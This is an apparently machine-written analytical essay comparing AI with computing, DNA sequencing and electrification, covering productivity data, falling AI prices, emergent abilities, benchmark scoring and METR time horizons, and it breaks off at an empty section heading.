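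A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill huge numbers of people.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the computer and the internet alongside electricity, which puts computing on the middle level. A comparison with computing can therefore at best support the claim that AI's effects will be about as large as computing's. A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, estimated that computing power had improved ten-billion-fold and added that this "has not fundamentally changed the nature of human existence". People may disagree, but few would say computers changed life as much as the move from farms to factories did.

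The strong conclusion therefore needs a further premise about how AI differs from computing. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but if machines replace brain power too, it isn't obvious what people would move to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest another premise, that AI may be a method that produces a whole cluster of technologies. Radical change seems to have required such clusters, and they find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused it alone.

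The weak conclusion is easier to defend, and there is already some evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the popularity of AI companions and the delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not yet materialised. They also mention Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's development up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Forecasters of computing also had more trouble predicting its social effects than its technical progress.

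### DNA sequencing

Computing is one case, and people picked it because its effects were large. A fairer test would include other technologies whose costs fell exponentially, such as DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the laboratories it funded.

| Period | Cost at start and end | Time for the cost to halve |
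|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 32 months |

Over the whole period the cost fell about 180,000-fold, compared with about 14,000-fold if it had halved every 18 months. The steepest decline began when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

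Some of the effects were new capabilities. Since 2011, laboratories have been able to screen a fetus for Down's syndrome from a sample of the mother's blood, because cheap sequencing lets them count enough of the fetal DNA fragments in it. Doctors can often find the cause of a child's rare disease where it would once have remained unknown. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Laboratories around the world then sequenced millions of samples and tracked the virus's evolution almost in real time.

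These are big changes for medicine and biology, but most people's daily lives are much the same. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases, if not all. A quarter of a century later, it has done so for relatively few. Sequencing is at most narrowly transformative, even though its price fell faster than the standard version of Moore's law would predict.

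The threshold model helps explain why. The institute's figures leave out most of the work of interpreting a genome, and the result is useful to a patient only if a doctor can act on it. These other costs barely fell. A person's genome also hardly changes, so most people need it read only once, whereas they can use more computation every day. Nor can a laboratory reprogram a sequencer for unrelated tasks, as it can a computer.

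The range of a technology's uses therefore matters more than how fast its price falls, so Altman's comparison of price trends is weaker evidence of AI's importance than he suggests. AI is much closer to computing than to sequencing in its range of uses, and that is a better reason to expect large effects. But two cases are too few to settle the question, and a proper test would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to their results.

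The comparison with computing also gives no date for AI's equivalent of the smartphone, because the history of computing doesn't show whether AI needs the same amount of time or the same fall in price. Nordhaus's yearly rates imply that computation became a few hundred billion times cheaper between the 1940s and the mid-2000s, just before smartphones took off. If AI needs as much time as computing did, its equivalent is about sixty years away. If it needs the same fall in price, that would take eleven or twelve years at Altman's rate of a tenfold fall each year.

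The argument also doesn't show whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Phones and Facebook both depended on the same cheap transistors, but phones helped poor Kenyan families through illness and failed harvests, while Facebook made American students slightly more depressed.

### Why electric motors took forty years

Economists have a different reason to doubt that AI will soon change much. EY's *Tech disruptions can inform the economic impact of AI* quotes Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, was growing by only about 0.5 percent a year in the United States at the time. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. Growth later rose to more than 2 percent a year between 1998 and 2005. Productivity takes about 140 years to double at 0.5 percent a year, compared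 with 35 years at 2 percent.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). London and New York had power stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

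Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had built them around steam. According to HNN, they stacked the floors around one huge engine, and belts drove every machine at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work and run each one only when they needed it. This required a new building and new ways of working, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still ran.

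Electricity took about forty years to supply half of factories' power, according to *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*. Then, between 1919 and 1929, productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to factories designed around electric power, which needed less capital as well as less labour. In June 2026, Rinehart (2026) presented this history to the US Senate as a guide to AI.

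The motor is a standard example of a general-purpose technology. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts a better bread oven, which makes bakers more productive, with steam power, which changed much of the economy. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to show how the difference affects growth. Better light made workers more productive, but once every workplace had it, productivity stayed at the higher level and lighting no longer added to growth. A technology that raises productivity by 10 percent over twenty years adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during that time, after which growth returns to normal. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps improving and other people keep inventing things that use it.

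A new technology may also seem to do harm for a time. Companies spend time training staff and reorganising, and official statistics count those hours but largely leave out the know-how they produce. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies it to AI. The J-curve is plausible, but a dip is a poor test of whether AI works, since companies that spend years reorganising around a useless technology would also see one.

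Sceptical forecasts also have a bad record. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Krugman argued that Metcalfe's law was flawed because most people have nothing to say to each other. This was a reasonable criticism of the formula, and Odlyzko and Tilly later made a similar one, but the productivity boom had already begun when Krugman made his prediction.

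### What the figures for 2026 show

By late 2026 AI was visibly affecting the American economy, mainly because companies were spending so much on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the boom.

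By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman stresses that this is one model, not the definitive truth. His simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so its results would be the same if the new data centres sat idle. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

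In July, according to 冯, Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. His best forecast was that productivity growth would rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10 percent. After ten years, output per hour would be 10 percent higher with 2.5 percent annual growth than with 1.5 percent. With 10 percent annual growth, it would be 2.6 times its starting level.

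Furman's forecast is optimistic for an economist, but the growth he predicts would be historically ordinary. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that American productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year afterwards. If he is right, AI would bring growth back to slightly above its post-war average, which fits the middle level of transformative AI and is far below the top one.

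Some economists think the rise has started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, believes US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and the economy is entering a "harvest phase". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), Federal Reserve economists, accept in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute most of the change to factors that were at work before generative AI spread. The timing supports this explanation, since few companies used AI heavily when productivity growth began to rise. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

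AI can have large effects on particular tasks but only a small effect on the whole economy. Baily and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made call centre workers 14 percent more productive and helped programmers finish a task almost 56 percent faster. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* cites a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, total output per hour would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Furman's guess of half a point is in the middle of that range.

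*AI: A Normal Technology?* describes a survey of 6,000 executives in which 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have huge effects, but over decades.

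Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where they gain experience slowly and mistakes can kill people. The company needed more than a decade to open a driverless taxi service.

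In their follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had only about 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day.

That last figure is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because users had to pick the reasoning models from a menu. The same guide reports that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI introduced software that picked a model automatically. One product change removed much of the apparent delay. Electric motors could not have spread this way, because nobody could upgrade every factory overnight.

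AI has other advantages over the motor. Its users already have phones, computers and internet connections, and much office work already takes place in software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver new abilities to everyone at once, but they think this speeds up the whole process only slightly, because the slowest stages come afterwards. They are probably right about hospitals, courts and schools. English courts began giving up their vans of legal files more than fifteen years after digital storage became cheaper than paper. But a programmer working alone has hardly any institution to wait for.

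In November 2026, as they launched a research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug took four years to discover and eight to test and approve, instantaneous discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, making development only 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too, with trials and approval in place of the part of a program that can't run in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues add that the next step is to ask whether trials could be made faster too.

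The normal-technology view is an objection to the strong conclusion and to short timetables. But it supports the weak conclusion, because Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from its technical logic alone.

### If AI automates invention

Better computers helped scientists with their calculations, but people still had to come up with the ideas. AI may be able to come up with ideas too, and this is the strongest reason to think the history of electricity and computing could be a misleading guide to its effects. Baily and colleagues distinguish general-purpose technologies from inventions that make research itself more productive, such as the microscope. They argue that generative AI is both. Inventions of the second kind can raise the growth rate for a long time because they make later discoveries easier.

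Doubling chip density came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and researchers take decades to raise and train. If AI systems could do this research, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips. Some of these systems could also improve AI itself, which is called recursive self-improvement.

How fast such a loop would run depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If AI improves at a rate proportional to its current level, it improves exponentially, like savings that earn interest. If the rate is proportional to the square of the level, the equations give infinite growth within a finite time, so in practice progress continues until chips, energy or something else runs short. The post from CITP considers a third possibility, in which the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of the level and progress is barely faster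 than linear.

The post uses chess to argue that the logarithm is plausible. Computing power grew exponentially for more than thirty years, while the best chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose only linearly. But the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another can expect to score 64 percent against them, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The programs' linear gain in rating was therefore an exponential gain in their odds of winning. Whether chess supports the post's argument depends on which of these measures is the better model for research.

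Computing had a mild version of the feedback loop, because faster computers helped engineers design the next chips. It didn't lead to an explosion, since each doubling got harder, and the pace eventually slowed. That is a reason for caution about expecting an explosion in AI, though people did most of the chip design throughout.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Their examples include programming tools that help AI researchers and the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that generations of mathematicians had failed to answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. Faster routine calculation would not have been enough to solve it, so a correct solution by AI would be a qualitative change in who does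 mathematics.

Kapoor and his co-authors tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor's team sees a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and tasks where it isn't. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it takes an expert to decide whether a research question was worth asking and whether the experiments answer it.

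AI research includes work that is easy to check, such as measuring whether a new method scores better, and work that takes judgment, such as deciding which idea deserves months of computing time. But most of its experiments run on computers, so it faces fewer outside obstacles than medicine does. If AI comes to automate any science from start to finish, AI research is a likely candidate. Faster progress in AI models would not by itself shorten a clinical trial, however.

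Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that it was hardly worth discussing because it couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI systems, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In 2026 they made measuring progress towards it the first item on their research agenda.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes tests for whether AI still fits the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Programming tools that assist human researchers do not meet this test. Another is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Most firms use AI little or not at all, so it has not yet put these institutions under that kind of strain.

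## Whether AI costs and abilities are following a similar path

Altman says the price of AI falls tenfold each year, and he compares this with Moore's Law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, the first rate would cut the price by a factor of 10 billion, while the second would produce about a hundredfold improvement.

| Rate of change | Per year | Per decade |
|---|---|---|
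| Doubling every 24 months | 1.4-fold | 32-fold |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |
| Threefold a year | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Tenfold a year | 10-fold | 10-billion-fold |

A tenfold improvement each year brings about the same gain in two years as doubling every 18 months brings in ten. But companies have sold access to large language models only since 2020, so nobody has seen that rate last for a decade.

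### Altman's figure of 150

Altman's example was that the price users pay to run a trained model, called the inference price, fell 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the same prices Microsoft announced for GPT-4 in spring 2023. The software developer Simon Willison recorded GPT-4o's launch prices, and The Decoder reported the cut that followed in August. The table also includes a smaller model, from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024).

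| Model | Date | Input price | Output price | Times cheaper than GPT-4 (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6 / 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200 / 100 |
| GPT-4o, new version | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12 / 6 |

The average of 200 and 100 is 150, so Altman probably used the price of GPT-4o mini by mistake. The smaller model matches GPT-4 reasonably well on some tasks. The research group Epoch AI lists it at 48 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4. But it scored 82 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, below GPT-4's 86 percent.

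Altman's example also doesn't match his own annual rate. A 150-fold fall over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024 works out at

150^(12/16) ≈ 43

or 43-fold a year. For GPT-4o itself, the fall was about fivefold in 14 months if three-quarters of the tokens are input, which is roughly fourfold a year. His tenfold rate lies between the two, so it's more reasonable than the example he gives for it.

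### The price of a fixed ability

A better test holds ability constant. Epoch AI picked scores on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach each one. The price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, which ends in early 2025, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not persist.

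The longest price series in the data fell at close to Altman's rate. In November 2021, the lowest price for matching GPT-3's score on MMLU was $60 per million tokens. By October 2024 it was 7 cents, a fall of about tenfold a year.

Later work found slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also reflects how many tokens a model uses. They found that the price of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

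Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or nearly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Du describes both rates as significantly faster than Moore's law, but the mid-range halving time of almost 19 months beats only the two-year version of the law, not the 18-month version. These figures track prices within each tier rather than the price of a fixed level of ability, and the models in both tiers also got much better over time.

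The evidence supports a fall in the cost of most fixed AI abilities by a factor of between three and a few dozen a year. Even the low end is faster than any sustained improvement in computing's price-performance. Benchmarks probably overstate the fall somewhat, because companies can train a small model to do well on test-like questions even if it remains worse than GPT-4 at other work.

### Chips, methods and margins

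The price of a token is the product of three things:

price = computation per token × cost of computation × markup

Better chips lower the cost of computation. In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the price-performance of processors used for AI doubled about every 2.1 years, a 1.4-fold improvement each year. If the other two factors had stayed constant, AI would have become cheaper at roughly the rate of Moore's law.

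The total supply of computing has grown faster than the amount a dollar buys. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rate in 2023 was about sixfold. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, customers have to spend 1.8 times as much to get 2.5 times the computing, so more of the growth comes from higher spending than from better chips.

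Raw computing power understates what new chips can do. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory can matter more than faster arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

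Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation, is harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on the computation F used to train it:

C = k × log F + b

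Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The three families gave quite different values of k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. One check supports the central estimate. The best models' ability rose by 0.55 a year in total, and if the central estimate is right, about 0.25 of that came from extra computation. That would take 4.5 times as much computation each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about fivefold growth.

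By this estimate, better methods account for slightly more than half of the gain in ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says he thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. He writes that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If the same is true of the models Ho and colleagues studied, they attributed to computation gains that came from better methods.

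Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of published methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. The experiments used about a ten-millionth of the computation of a leading model, so they miss methods that help only at large scale.

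Ho and colleagues' figure of six is for training, and the effect on inference prices is smaller. Under a common rule, developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, so training computation grows with the square of the model's size. A sixfold saving in training computation then corresponds to a model about 2.4 times smaller (the square root of 6), which is about 2.4 times cheaper to run.

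Gundlach and colleagues estimated the saving in inference directly. They looked at open models, which any company may run, so competition keeps prices near cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, which is close to 2.4. Multiplying that progress by the 1.4-fold gain from chips gives about fourfold. Since overall prices fell 5- to 10-fold, falling markups may account for much of the rest.

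Some price cuts may reflect smaller markups. OpenAI halved the input price of GPT-4o less than three months after launch, which The Decoder thought was probably a response to competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of one model by 46 percent soon after releasing it, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. But a company that charges five times its costs can cut its price only fivefold before it loses money. Markups can also rise again when computing is scarce. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

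This makes Altman's rate a poor basis for a ten-year forecast. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of ten billion in a decade. Chips improving 1.4-fold a year would account for a factor of about 30, and the remaining factor of over 300 million would have to come almost entirely from better methods.

### Why AI bills can rise

Even as the price of a fixed ability collapsed, the best models remained expensive. These are OpenAI's prices for its GPT-6 models in 2026, per million tokens:

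| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Astra's output price is only a sixth lower than GPT-4's was in 2023. Some models have cost far more. In March 2025 OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, 1,000 times the price of GPT-4o mini (Willison, 2025). Bell described the same pattern in computers, where an established class keeps its price and gains performance while cheaper classes form below it.

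Newer models also use more tokens per task. In 2023, a short exchange with GPT-4, with 500 tokens each way, cost 4.5 cents. Suppose an AI agent running on Astra takes 100 steps to fix a program, and at each step it rereads 50,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 1,000 new ones. OpenAI charges only $1 per million tokens for text the model has recently read, so the rereading costs about $5 and the writing another $5. The total of about $10 is over 200 times the cost of the GPT-4 exchange, though the agent also does far more work.

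A better model can cost more per attempt and still be cheaper for a whole task, because fewer attempts fail. If someone can recognise a correct result, the average cost of getting one is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose a cheap model costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in 20, while an expensive one costs $3 and succeeds nine times in ten. A correct result then costs $4.00 from the cheap model and $3.33 from the expensive one. If a person also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $104 and $8.89. OpenAI makes this argument for Astra, which it says needs fewer tokens and fewer retries.

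### More is different

AI could cross cost thresholds as computing did, even if it only got cheaper at what it already does. It is also gaining new abilities, and these may have thresholds too.

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that large collections of simple things behave in ways that aren't obvious from the laws governing their parts. A single atom, for example, can't be a superconductor. Steinhardt applies this idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. His best example is cheap storage, which let researchers replace rules written by people with software that learns from examples. Researchers had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first such model until 1988, trained on nearly three million sentences from the Canadian parliament. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000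 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Storing MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits that became a standard test, would have cost $4,000 in 1981 but only a few dollars when it appeared in 1998.

Steinhardt's other examples come from larger models and longer training. He lists four such changes, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and suggests that they are becoming more frequent. Four cases are too few to establish that, and he concedes that recent ones are easier to remember. The storage example is more convincing because the prices explain why an old idea became practical when it did.

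A forecaster who only extends existing trends will miss abilities that don't exist yet. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise economic output by only 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied together the share of work that language models could do, the share of that work that would be worth automating, and the saving on each task. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of existing models, but thinks AI will learn to do other work too. He thinks extrapolation works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent.

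### Jumps that depend on the metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and larger ones suddenly succeeded. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

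Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability p^L.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole 4-digit answer | Whole 20-digit answer |
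|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | about 0% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 50 to 95 percent per digit can produce roughly the jump in arithmetic scores that GPT-3 showed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two metrics that give no credit for coming close. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a harsh metric.

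Their explanation covers many cases, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when the metrics gave partial credit.

A jump that comes from an all-or-nothing metric can be real for a user. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with even one wrong digit. Sceptics once used the same formula to argue against integrated circuits, but manufacturers gradually made components more reliable, and chips with more and more components became worth selling.

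### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent.

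The scoring exaggerates how sudden this was. The test scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that finishes every level scores 1 percent if it takes ten times as many actions as a person, 25 percent if it takes twice as many, and about 70 percent if it takes 1.2 times as many. The early models also failed levels outright and scored zero on them. Still, any metric would show the progress, because models went from playing hopelessly to playing almost as efficiently as people in eight months.

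The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, without any change to the model itself.

Ho and colleagues expect most benchmarks to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if ability improves at a constant rate. In their model a benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and a model of ability C scores

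1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model that starts one unit below the difficulty of a benchmark with a steepness of 5 scores under 1 percent. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, as it did among the best models, the score reaches 10 percent after one year, 62 percent after two, and 96 percent after three.

### Longer tasks and faster progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in hours of human work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

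| Model | Release | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's time horizon grew twelvefold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold again in the next 12 months. The last estimate is rough because METR had few tasks as long as 12 hours. Companies have released several stronger models since.

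Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues warned that their method for detecting speed-ups gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so agreement between different measures matters.

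A newer measure, pretraining loss, points to a much larger change in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The recent rate is based on only a few models, and loss does not measure what a model learns in later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on Epoch AI's index by November 2026.

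How large these gains look depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each step is the same amount hotter. For example, a rise of 0.55 a year is a straight line on Ho and colleagues' scale, but it corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether ability itself is growing exponentially, but there is a definite answer to whether a model can do a given job well enough to be worth using.

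### When gradual progress becomes useful

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50 percent of the time, a success rate too low for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80 percent on tasks about a fifth as long. If the same curve continues, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, 90 percent on tasks of about an hour and 99 percent on tasks of three or four minutes.

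Suppose a company pays someone $100 for a two-hour task. An AI model would do it for $1, but each failure costs $500 to fix because nobody checks the work first. The same curve gives the average cost of using the model as its horizon doubles.

| Time horizon | Success on a two-hour task | Average cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $251 |
| 4 hours | 64% | $179 |
| 8 hours | 77% | $117 |
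| 16 hours | 86% | $73 |
| 32 hours | 92% | $43 |

The model improves at every step, but in the first three rows the company should keep paying the person. It should hand the whole task to the model somewhere between a horizon of 8 hours and one of 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, the model would go from more expensive than the person to clearly cheaper within four months. If many companies face similar costs, they will reach that point at about the same time.

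The cost of a mistake affects the date as much as the technology does. If a mistake costs $5,000, the success rate has to exceed 98 percent, which on this curve takes a horizon of nearly 200 hours. If a mistake costs $150 because someone catches it early, a two-hour horizon is already enough. Programmers can often find errors cheaply by running tests, so software should reach its threshold well before medicine or law, even if models are equally good at all three.

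## How AI is changing communication so far

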